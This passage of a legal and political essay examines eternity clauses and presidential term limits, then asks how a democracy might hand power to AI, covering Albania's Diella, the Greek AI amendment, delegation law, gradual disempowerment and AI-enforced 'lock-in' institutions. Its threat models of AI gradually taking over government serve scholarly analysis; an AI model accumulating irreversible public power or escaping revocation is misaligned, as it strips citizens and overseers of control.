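The survey covers all presidential term limits, and parliaments could lawfully amend most of them, so it does not measure what an eternity clause adds. It also provides little evidence about deterrence. Around two-thirds of the presidents who reached their limit left without resisting, and some of them might have stayed if the rule had been easier to change. The Senegalese ruling of 2024 came too late to be included.

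### How a written limit could help

A president commands the police and the army, so no higher authority can make him leave office. Political scientists such as Barry Weingast and James Fearon explain that many presidents leave anyway because they expect that staying would provoke more resistance than they could survive. But few people will risk protesting or disobeying an order unless they expect enough others to do the same.

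Suppose a protest needs 60 people to succeed, and 80 would join if they expected it to succeed. All 80 may still stay at home, because each doubts that enough others will come. A clear written limit can remove this doubt. If the constitution requires the president to leave on 1 June and he is still giving orders on 2 June, everybody can see that he has broken the rule and knows that others can see it too. The Athenian oath to kill tyrants may have worked in a similar way.

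In *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, Ingham (2025) explains that the theory requires enough people who are willing to defend democracy if they expect others to join them. If too many citizens put their own party first, the rest will not protest even a flagrant breach. The breach must also be obvious, and people must be confident that others see it as a breach. If half of the 80 willing protesters think the president has found a lawful way to stay, the other 40 know that they are too few and do nothing.

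Would-be autocrats therefore have good reason to move gradually and to choose acts that are arguably legal. Ingham adds that such acts do lasting damage. When some citizens protest and others do not, each group suspects the other of caring only about its own side, so they trust each other less when a clear breach comes. This can happen even if the disputed act was lawful.

El Salvador fits the theory well. By the time the assembly openly broke the eternity clause in 2025, a court had already approved one re-election, voters had re-elected the president by a huge margin, and many people who objected were afraid to say so. A friendly court is probably useful to a president because its ruling, though it rarely convinces lawyers, gives everybody else grounds to think the matter is disputed. In Tunisia the breach was sudden and public, but too few people wanted to defend the parliament the president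 had suspended. In France the constitutional limit was unclear to begin with, and the German army occupied more than half the country.

The theory is hard to test, though, because almost any outcome can be made to fit it in hindsight, by saying that the line was clear if people resisted and blurred if they didn't. The failed amendments give it some support, since an amendment is a public event with a date for opponents to organise around, but many of the presidents who failed were also weaker to start with. The theory still gives drafters a practical reason to write specific limits, since a crowd or an army officer can apply "two terms of five years" much more easily than "the republican form of government".

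### What else do eternity clauses protect?

The constitutional lawyer Silvia Suteu, in *Eternity Clauses in Democratic Constitutionalism* (2021), objects that scholars assume eternity clauses protect democracy because they take Germany's as their model. She argues that many such clauses record the bargains of whoever held power when the constitution was written. They may put an official religion, a single national language or a unitary state beyond amendment, and minorities then learn that they can never change the terms on which they belong to the country.

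Turkey's 1982 constitution, written under military rule, makes secularism and the status of Turkish as the state's language unamendable. In February 2008, 411 of parliament's 550 members voted for amendments to let women wear headscarves at university. The Constitutional Court annulled them that June, ruling that they violated the principle of secularism. Niger's 1999 constitution also protected a narrower interest. The article that barred changes to the two-term limit also barred changes to an amnesty for the soldiers behind the coups of 1996 and 1999.

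Defenders of eternity clauses can answer that Suteu's argument is about what to protect. A clause that guarantees free elections, legal opposition and free speech lets an excluded minority campaign for change, whereas one that guarantees a national religion permanently takes a decision away from voters. Van den Bergh's argument that democracies must be able to correct their mistakes supports the first kind of clause and counts against the second. This reply is persuasive as a guide for drafters, but it doesn't fully answer Suteu, because drafters usually have interests of their own and seldom protect only what the theory recommends.

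Even a clause that protects democracy can make a political conflict worse by closing every legal route to change. Honduras's truth commission thought this might have contributed to the 2009 crisis. Landau and Sheppard defend the Honduran term limit but mention milder protections, such as requiring larger majorities and restricting timing. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that presidents are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return to office after a break, because they can leave without giving up hope of regaining power. The break also gives rivals time to grow stronger.

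These alternatives have weaknesses too. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary could meet a two-thirds requirement without opposition votes, and Vladimir Putin spent his break from the Russian presidency as prime minister while an ally was president. Requiring votes by two successive legislatures is more promising, but the first vote has to come before the election so that voters can remove the members who supported it.

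## What would count as handing self-government to an AI system, and does the law already forbid it?

A democracy would hand its self-government to an AI system if it let the system make the important decisions and could no longer limit, supervise or reverse them. No democracy has done this. Some constitutions, including Germany's, already forbid the most open way of doing it, which is to pass a statute that makes a machine the lawmaker. The law offers much less protection against officials who keep their powers on paper but stop using their own judgement.

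### Four ways to use AI in government

People in government most commonly use AI systems for advice. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often asked ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, but they had elected the parliament that chose Kristersson, and he remained answerable for how he used the advice.

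An AI system can also decide individual cases under rules that people have written. In 2025 tax offices in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia began using AI to sort income tax returns, so that simple ones could be processed without an official. Parliament still sets the tax rates, and a taxpayer can object to the result and get a human decision.

A third possibility is that an AI system sets the rules itself. No democracy is known to allow this. The nearest example comes from the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. In April 2025 its government announced an AI system that would draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments, though officials would still adopt the laws.

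Finally, officials may formally approve what an AI system produces without judging it. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel told staff that the rules only had to be "good enough". Gemini is just an adviser if staff check each draft properly, but if they sign whatever it produces, it has in effect written the law. The signed document does not show which of these happened. One measure is how long reviewers spend on each decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through an automated process.

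The table applies the five questions that separate delegation from abdication.

| Question | AI advises | AI decides cases | AI sets the rules | Officials sign without judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wide is the grant? | No legal power | One type of case | As wide as the statute | No legal power, but in practice everything they sign |
| When does it end? | When officials stop asking | When parliament changes the rules | On the statute's end date, if it has one | No date, because nobody decided to start |
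| Can the grantor revoke it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the AI also controls repeal | Yes |
| Can the holder enlarge it? | No | No | Possibly, through the rules it sets | Not in law, but officials may pass it more work |
| Could people still rule without it? | Yes | Yes, if they keep trained staff | Doubtful after many years | Doubtful after many years |

Letting an AI system give advice or decide individual cases is delegation at most. A statute that let it set rules would be an enabling act, which could be harmless or disastrous depending on its terms. Letting the system set parking charges for one year would be delegation, but giving it permanent power to make any law would be abdication.

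Unexamined approval is harder to classify because it raises practical concerns even though the legal answers are reassuring. A legislature that has left mercury limits to a ministry for thirty years can still hire the ministry's toxicologists. If an AI system has done their work for that long, there may be no toxicologists to hire.

### Albania's AI "minister"

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" called Diella. He promised that it would take all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and that this would make tenders "100-percent corruption-free", as Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reported. Diella had been an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, since January and had helped to issue 36,600 documents.

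The legal text did much less. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), the disputed passages make the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. They give Diella no power of its own, so Rama legally holds whatever authority comes with the project.

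Rama relied on this when the avatar appeared on a screen in parliament on 18 September. He told members that Diella came under his responsibilities and could therefore speak only during his speaking time (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*). The avatar answered critics by pointing out that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

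Diella has done far less than Rama promised. In February 2026 it was technically still a chatbot, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj described bringing AI into procurement as a goal for the following autumn (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

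In November 2026 Rama announced that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* describes his plan. Diella would assemble each company's file from more than 40 public registers and supervise the technical specifications, cost estimates and evaluation of bids. People would make the decisions, although Rama had promised fourteen months earlier that Diella would make all of them.

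### The case in the Constitutional Court

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the passages on Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. They also argued that he had bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. The constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, and a computer program is not eligible.

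The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It began with the principle that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and that AI cannot change who is responsible and accountable for them. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints the statement in full.

The judges then held that they could not review the decrees on any of the three grounds available:

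- The Court can review general rules, but these passages concerned only the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members had not shown that the decrees affected any power of theirs.
- It can check whether an office-holder is eligible, but Diella does not hold an office.

The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. They describe Diella as a program for processing data in public procurement, with no legal personality and no ministry. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the passages as unconstitutional, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

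The decrees remain in force because the Court found that Diella was not a minister, but they have little legal meaning. The statement of principle may matter more in the long run, since a company that lost a contract because of a decision by Diella alone could cite it. The Court based the principle on the rule of law and the requirement that officials act under legal authority, but it did not settle whether parliament could supply that authority by statute.

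In a separate dispute over the avatar's appearance, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government for one million euros because she had agreed to let it use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant but not for a minister.

Diella is not a case of abdication, because it covers one field, Rama can switch it off, and it cannot enlarge its own role. The greater danger is that the people who control the software could use it to hide their own decisions. An official who favours a friend's company has to do so in a file that an auditor can read, whereas changing how the software scores bids could have the same effect and be much harder to spot.

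Albania has few safeguards against this. Two Albanian civil society groups, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), point out that the country's AI guidance is not binding and provides no mechanism for supervision. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials of the agency that runs Diella, the AI minister, during an investigation into suspected tender-rigging and abuse of office. A commentary published by European Western Balkans (2025) calls Diella an extension of Rama's authoritarian leadership style.

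### Who may receive the power to make law?

Most constitutions were written before anyone considered giving a machine public power, though Greece's government has proposed a provision on AI. Older rules on delegation still apply. In Germany, Article 80(1) of the Basic Law limits what parliament may delegate and lists who may receive the power to issue statutory instruments: the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments. A statute that gave this power to an AI system would be void. Parliament could amend the Basic Law to add AI systems to the list, but the eternity clause would still protect democracy and the separation of powers.

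Article 80 does not stop a minister from signing an instrument that an AI system wrote. The minister would be legally responsible for it, just as ministers are responsible for texts their civil servants write.

Britain has no comparable barrier, because its parliament can pass any statute. An ordinary majority could authorise an AI system to make regulations, and an ordinary majority in a later parliament could repeal the authorisation.

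The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The Supreme Court lets Congress delegate rule-making to agencies if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This is a weak test, and the Court has not struck down a statute for failing it since 1935. The Court has been stricter about delegation to private parties. In 1936 it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors.

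Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that neither rule prevents agencies from using machine learning, even to choose regulations. Their argument has two main parts:

1. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. If officials write the function, they give the system a more precise principle than many that courts have accepted from Congress, such as "the public interest".
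2. The coal producers had a financial interest in the rules they set. An algorithm has no business of its own, so it is more like a measuring instrument than a private company.

Both points fit a system that an agency has built for one task, such as predicting which factories are likely to break pollution rules, but they fit a general-purpose language model less well. A company trains the model, mostly for other purposes, and the agency adds instructions in ordinary prose, so officials have no precise objective function to point to. The company may also have an interest in the outcome, for instance if the regulation concerns AI or data centres.

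Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron made a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Congress gives agencies power because their staff have expertise and can exercise judgement, so an agency that hands its work to software it does not understand gives up the qualities that justified its power. Between 2013 and 2015, for example, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud without human review. A later check of about 22,000 of these findings showed that 93 per cent were wrong.

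Coglianese and Alicia Lai replied in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that human officials are also biased, inconsistent and hard to understand. They would have agencies compare a system with the people it would replace and use whichever does better. This comparison works well for tasks with a measurable result, such as detecting fraud. It helps less with deciding whose interests should come first, because people disagree about what "better" means. Voters can dismiss a politician who makes that decision badly, even if it came from a very accurate system.

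In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided a case close to the problem of unexamined approval. The Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies for a fund that subsidises phone and internet access. A private company prepares the figures behind the charge, and under the Commission's rules they count as approved if the Commission does nothing for fourteen days. A lower court had treated this as approval without real review. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, reasoning that the company only advises and the Commission remains in control. An agency could defend AI-written figures in the same way, as long as it kept the right to reject them.

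### Rules on automated decisions

European law puts more weight on whether a person actually made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions if the person has explicitly consented, a contract requires them, or EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards.

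An employer or agency cannot escape the rule just by having a person sign off on an automated decision. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. That December the European Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a German company that calculates credit scores. The company argued that the banks decided who got a loan. The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score.

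These rulings let judges identify unexamined approval by asking whether the reviewers had the time, information and authority to disagree, and how often they did. But Article 22 only protects individuals against decisions about themselves. It would help a woman if an AI system had stopped her benefits, but not if a minister had signed an AI-written regulation that cut everyone's benefits. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar gap. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess benefit claims or help judges, but not those that draft laws.

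Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's general statute on administrative procedure has drawn a clearer line. It lets authorities issue an administrative act, such as a permit, entirely by machine if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves no discretion or room for evaluation. With such a provision, a machine may issue a permit that the law grants to every adult who pays a fixed fee, but it may not decide whether to exempt a house from a height limit, because an official has to weigh the owner's wishes against the neighbours'.

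This condition keeps value judgements with people, but it is only ordinary law, so parliament can make exceptions by statute. It also covers only fully automated acts, so section 35a does not apply if an official signs the exemption after glancing at an AI system's recommendation.

### Nuclear weapons

US law also addresses the use of AI in nuclear launches, where a mistake would be hardest to undo. In December 2024 Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, meaning that a person must act before a weapon is launched. The provision sets no penalty. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

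The wording protects how the president's order is carried out more clearly than how the president reaches it. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If AI systems had identified the missiles, estimated the damage and ranked the possible responses, the president might have little chance to question their analysis before deciding, and officers could still carry out every required human action.

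### Losing control without deciding to

All these rules apply to an identifiable act, such as a statute, a decree or a decision about a person. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that people could lose control of their societies without any such act. They call this gradual disempowerment.

They argue that voting is only one way people influence governments. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives rulers a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems can do these jobs better and more cheaply, companies and states will come under pressure to use them, and a country that refuses may fall behind its rivals. As governments depend less on their citizens, they have less reason to respond to them. Oil-rich states that barely tax their people are a rough parallel.

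Changes in one area then speed up changes in others. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can pay for lobbying and media campaigns, which lead to laws that favour more AI. Elections may continue, but the winners would depend on systems they do not understand and could not replace. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

This account doesn't require anyone to misuse an AI system or any system to disobey. In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the paper argued that even a loyal AI representative for every person might not be enough. States in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because the diplomats would also be better at making threats and spotting traps. The co-author was unsure, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder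 as everyone becomes smarter.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out that people notice what is happening to them and organise, strike and vote. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He thinks people are unlikely to slide into powerlessness without real opposition, but he does not predict a calm future either, since he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict.

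The record of presidential term limits partly supports him. Popular resistance stopped most of the failed amendments, often against presidents who controlled the police and the budget. So the path Kulveit and colleagues describe is far from inevitable, and the early stages should leave plenty of time to object.

However, resistance works partly because rulers need the people who are resisting. In January 1933 Hitler hesitated to ban the Communist Party because he feared a general strike. A government whose railways, power stations and tax offices ran on AI would have much less to fear from a strike. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest while people still do most of the work, and voters who wanted to limit their dependence on AI would do better to act then.

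## Could an entrenched provision stop a democracy from handing power to AI?

An entrenched provision could stop a parliament from openly giving an AI system power that later parliaments could not take back. It would do much less to stop officials from giving up power without a vote. Greece is considering a constitutional provision on AI, but the proposed sentence is about the purpose of AI rather than who governs.

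### The Greek proposal

On 7 May 2026 Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, outlined many constitutional changes to his party's members of parliament. One would provide that AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society" (translated in AP's *Greece, Birthplace of Democracy, Seeks to Put Humanity Ahead of AI*, 2026), and that its risks should be reduced and its advantages used. The same sentence is the first item in the *Αιτιολογική Έκθεση*, the formal proposal that members of the governing party, New Democracy, signed on 2 June.

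Two successive parliaments, with an election in between, must approve an amendment to the Greek constitution. One must pass it with at least 180 of the 300 votes and the other with at least 151, in either order, as The Press Project explains. The present parliament has to vote twice. None of the governing party's proposals reached 180 votes on 27 July, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026), and none did on 16 September.

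In the September vote, 161 members supported the AI provision, 95 opposed it and 37 voted "present", which in this procedure means taking no position for now. Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reports that every provision put to the vote goes forward. Each now needs 180 votes in the next parliament, which Greeks must elect by the summer of 2027. If that parliament split the same way, 19 of the 37 undecided members would have to vote yes. We can infer little about opinion on AI from these figures, though, because the provisions on press freedom, universities and property received almost identical totals.

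Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in To Vima that a vague mention of AI in the Greek constitution would be symbolic. He wanted enforceable duties that would let people challenge decisions made with AI, make named humans answer for those decisions, and have independent bodies audit the systems. He also worried that power would move from elected representatives to the private companies that own the software, many of them outside Greece.

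His article doesn't discuss the proposal's wording, which includes none of the duties he listed. Its grammatical subject is AI, which nobody can take to court, and it assigns no one a specific duty. It also omits democracy, so an AI government that made Greeks rich, left them alone and could never be voted out might satisfy it, unless judges decided that "freedom" includes political freedom.

Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, told state radio that the changes would be a long-term guardrail because AI affects all human rights in daily life. A similar phrase has had some effect in Chile. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to say that scientific and technological development serves people, and required lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information it produces. In 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court relied on the amendment when it ordered Emotiv, a company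 selling headsets that record brain signals, to delete a former senator's data. But the Chilean amendment specifically protects brain activity, while the Greek sentence doesn't name anything so specific to protect.

Greece already has an eternity clause, Article 110 of its constitution, which puts the parliamentary republic and the separation of powers, among other things, beyond amendment. Those rules would probably do more than the new AI provision to stop a Greek parliament from making an AI system the lawmaker. Article 110 would not protect the AI provision itself, so later parliaments could delete it, though they would have to wait five years before starting another revision.

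### Other limits on machine power

A June 2018 ruling by France's Constitutional Council comes closer to limiting government by machine. The Council held that an agency may not base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This covers only individual decisions, but it keeps the agency in control of the rules the algorithm applies.

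Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood. An ordinary majority can repeal them, and they would not stop an official from following a machine's instructions.

Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that using algorithms to allocate welfare or determine legal status is an act of rule. Drawing on early modern Protestant political thought, they conclude that the governed must authorise such power, law must constrain it, and those it affects must be able to hold it to account. They also defend a right to resist systems that impose an orthodoxy. These are principles for judging whether power is legitimate, and a court would need more definite rules.

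### An illustrative provision

The German Constitutional Court's Lisbon judgment supplies more definite conditions, although the judges wrote them for the European Union. A transfer of power must be specific, limited and revocable, and the recipient must not be able to define its own powers. A provision that applied these conditions to AI might read:

1. Parliament may let an automated system exercise public power only through a statute that states the task and its purpose.
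2. The statute must limit what the system may decide, so that elected bodies keep the main political decisions.
3. Parliament may withdraw the power at any time by an ordinary majority.
4. The system may not enlarge its powers or settle disputes about how far they reach.
5. No amendment may weaken these rules, including this one.

For this purpose, a system exercises public power if its decisions bind people without an official having to approve them. The table shows how the rules apply to three cases.

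| Rule | AI awards benefits, subject to appeal | AI controls interest rates permanently | Parliament passes AI-drafted laws unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated task and purpose | Met | Met | Does not apply |
| Limited | Met | Met if the statute sets a target and a range | Does not apply |
| Revocable | Met | Broken | Does not apply |
| No power over its own powers | Met if people hear the appeals | Broken if the system chooses how to measure inflation | Does not apply |
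| Result | Allowed | Void | Allowed |

In the first case, suppose a statute gives 250 euros a month towards rent to any family of three with an income below 1,800 euros. An AI system checks the applications, and a human tribunal hears appeals. Parliament has decided who should get help, and it can change the amount or return the work to officials. The provision would not guarantee accurate decisions. The Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud could have met all four conditions if a statute had authorised it, so applicants would still need the protection of ordinary administrative law.

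The interest-rate statute fails because it is permanent, which means the AI system would never come up for replacement. Supporters could object that the European Central Bank is nearly as hard to control, since changing its mandate takes a treaty that every member state must ratify. But governments choose the Bank's six executive directors, each for a single eight-year term, so they replace the whole board within that time.

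Parliament could still use AI to set interest rates under a statute it can repeal. A possible model is the Bank of England Act 1998, an ordinary statute that gave the Bank control of interest rates and lets the Treasury give it orders for a limited period in extreme circumstances. A statute for an AI system would also have to specify the inflation index. Otherwise the system could meet a 2 per cent target by choosing an index that left out whatever was getting more expensive.

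An entrenched provision against handing power to AI does not stop a parliament from passing AI-drafted laws unread. The members cast the votes, so the decision is legally theirs, and no statute has given the AI system any power. Nor can a court check whether the members understood the bill they passed.

A court can check whether legislators had time to read a bill. In July 2023 the German Constitutional Court ordered the Bundestag to postpone its final votes on a heating law after a member, Thomas Heilmann, complained that he had not had enough time to study it. In 2012 the American senator Rand Paul proposed giving senators one day for every 20 pages of a bill. The Greek revision includes a general duty to consult the public before passing laws. Rules like these give members a chance to read what they vote on, but members can use the time for something else or ask the AI system that drafted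 the bill to summarise it.

### Power that moves without a statute

Unread laws are one example of a wider weakness in entrenched provisions. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would come through many small choices. A provision that only restricts statutes cannot prevent this, because no statute would cause it.

One reply is to make the small choices visible and put them to a vote. The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since December 2022. A parliament could require every agency to register its systems, then vote each year on whether to keep them. The register could also record how often officials overrule each system, though a low rate may mean either that the system is good or that nobody is checking it.

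Auditors could test whether officials review the files they approve by planting obvious errors in some of them, much as airports test X-ray screeners by adding images of fake weapons to real luggage scans. If officials approve 48 of 50 files with planted errors, they are probably not checking most of the files they approve. The test would measure how often officials in an agency approve files without checking them, but it would not show whether a whole society was becoming dependent on AI.

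A grant of power to AI may also remain legally revocable after the people who could do the work have gone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong but deprives them of the practice they need to do it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, but any loss of skill caused by AI happened within months.

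Drafters could respond by adding practical reversibility to the third rule, for example by requiring the state to be able to resume any task within a year. A court could then test this by ordering officials to process claims for a week with the system switched off. Such a test works for tasks with a recognisable right answer, but it could not measure a cabinet's ability to weigh spending on hospitals against spending on roads.

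A government could get around an entrenched provision by calling its AI ruler an adviser, much as Augustus ruled Rome without the title of dictator. Suppose a statute required ministers to follow the system's advice unless they rejected it in writing within fourteen days. Ministers would formally make every decision, but most decisions would take effect because no minister had rejected the advice in time. A government could also pass twenty narrow statutes, each harmless on its own, that together delegated most of its work to the AI.

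The best reply is to define public power by its effect. The European Court of Justice did this in 2023 when it treated a credit score as a decision because banks relied on it so heavily. Judges applying the illustrative provision could ask whether silence counts as approval, and could consider related grants of power together. But while this definition gives judges flexibility, the public would find it harder to apply, so a breach would be less obvious to them. That could weaken resistance if, as Barry Weingast's theory holds, resistance depends on everyone seeing that the government has crossed a line.

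### Who would enforce it?

Presidents who control the courts have usually been able to break unamendable rules, and a rule about AI would be no safer from them. It would also have its own weakness, because judges may rely on the AI systems they are supposed to restrain. In December 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a generative AI tool that helps summarise cases and draft documents. If a court and a ministry used the same model, a flaw in it could lead both to misread a statute in the same way, even if nobody intended this.

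Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that judges may use AI for support but may not let it replace their own reasoning. A constitution could go further and require judges to decide disputes about an AI system's powers without using AI. Such cases would probably be rare, so the extra work would be manageable, but judges would have to stay in practice at reading long files without AI.

A very different proposal is to let AI systems do the enforcing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, could make institutions last far longer than any have so far. The argument has three steps:

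1. People could store an AI system's goals exactly, with copies in many places. If the meaning of a rule became unclear centuries later, officials could restart an original copy and ask it.
2. AI systems could do all the work the institution needs, so it would not depend on people whose loyalties might change. Designers could test the systems, reset them often, and let many copies outvote any whose values had drifted.
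3. An institution that already dominated its rivals could use loyal AI systems to detect and stop anyone who tried to overthrow it.

They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and are less sure of the second step than of the other two.

Machines designed to obey the constitution could solve the main problem with eternity clauses, which is that they depend on people to enforce them. Such machines would have let in the members of Tunisia's parliament whom soldiers kept out of their building in 2021. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to have an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting. A rule that elections must take place every four years could then hold even if the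 army and judges were loyal to a president who wanted to break it.

The same technology would preserve a bad rule just as well. In 1861 the US Congress proposed a permanent ban on abolishing slavery by amendment. A machine-enforced version of that ban could have outlasted every later majority that opposed it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists AI-enforced institutions among the developments that could set the course of the future for a very long time. In another post, *Is there anything we can do*, he compares such institutions to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the US Constitution, and treating their reading of it as final.

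Machine enforcement would also either fail to protect the illustrative provision or violate it. If parliament can switch off the enforcing systems, a parliament that wants to abolish elections will switch them off first. If it can't, it has given them a power it cannot take back, which is abdication even if their only task is to protect democracy. Citizens would lose the protection they have when a regime's forces can refuse to support it. The Athenian fleet at Samos helped to bring down the Four Hundred by refusing to recognise them, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime without human supporters need not fear desertion.

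A more modest use of the idea would leave people in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that developers build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Such refusals would partly replace the check that once came from soldiers and clerks who might disobey. The AI would have no authority to govern, and a legislature could still change the rules that define an illegal order, though a captured legislature could change them too.

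### Rival states and later generations

Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit their use of AI may fall behind those that don't. A general with seconds to intercept a missile cannot wait for parliament to debate.

The illustrative provision would not require that. Parliament could authorise automatic missile defence, as long as the statute specified the task and parliament could end the arrangement. Speed comes from letting a machine act without approval in each case, and seldom depends on the arrangement being permanent. Rivals sometimes accept the same limit. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the agreement cannot be enforced.

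But being unable to change one's mind is sometimes useful. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states that do not trust each other could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. The compromise would be worth much less if any member could withdraw its consent at will. The illustrative provision would therefore prevent a democracy from joining some arms treaties that might make it safer. In the Lisbon judgment, the German judges thought the people themselves could decide to join a European federal state, even though parliament could not. A referendum could similarly approve such a treaty, but later voters would still be unable to reverse the result.

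Many economists think an independent central bank controls inflation better because politicians cannot easily cut interest rates before an election. An AI system that parliament could overrule by a simple majority might lose some of the benefit of such independence. The loss would be modest, since the Bank of England has been able to act independently even though Britain's Parliament could take back control of interest rates by ordinary statute.

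The ban could also remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Silvia Suteu's criticism that eternity clauses often preserve their drafters' concerns applies strongly to a technology that changes every few months. Drafters working in 2026 may be wrong about what future AI systems can do, or about whether some of them deserve a share in political decisions. The four conditions are less likely to become outdated than a list of forbidden uses, because they allow almost any use that people can reverse. The fifth rule is more vulnerable, so it would be safer to let two successive parliaments change the provision, with an election between them and a free referendum at the end. A government could still persuade voters to abolish the provision, but it could not do so during a brief panic.

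### Softer tools

Parliaments can also limit AI without entrenching anything, by putting an end date on any power they grant it. The end date forces them to reconsider the grant, and no judge has to interpret it. Britain has long controlled its armed forces this way. The statute that provides for military discipline lapses unless Parliament passes a new one every five years and approves its continuation every year in between. These renewals are now a formality, but a government that stopped calling Parliament would soon have no legal basis for commanding its troops.

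End dates work only if parliament can let the power lapse without serious disruption. If an AI system pays two million pensions and no official knows how to pay them, members will renew its authority however badly it performs, because the payments would otherwise stop.

Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring a larger majority each time a legislature renews emergency powers, because such powers should end. This rule would suit an AI system that took over rationing during a war, but it would let a small minority shut down a permanent service that worked well, such as a benefits system. A parliament could avoid this by requiring rising majorities only for AI systems that set rules, and a simple majority for those that do narrow, routine tasks.

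A duty to keep trained staff deals most directly with the loss of skill. Suppose an agency receives 200,000 benefit claims a year and one official can handle 500, so it would need 400 officials to do all the work without AI. If the law required officials to decide a random 5 per cent of claims without AI, 20 officials would stay practised in the work. If parliament then switched the system off and each experienced official could train five newcomers in six months, the agency would have 120 officials after six months and 720 after a year, which is more than the 400 it needs, whereas an agency with no experienced officials would have nobody to start the training.

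Agencies could also use the claims decided by hand to check whether the system was any better than people, a comparison Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai want them to make. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training, but it does not require them to keep anyone who could do the job without the system.

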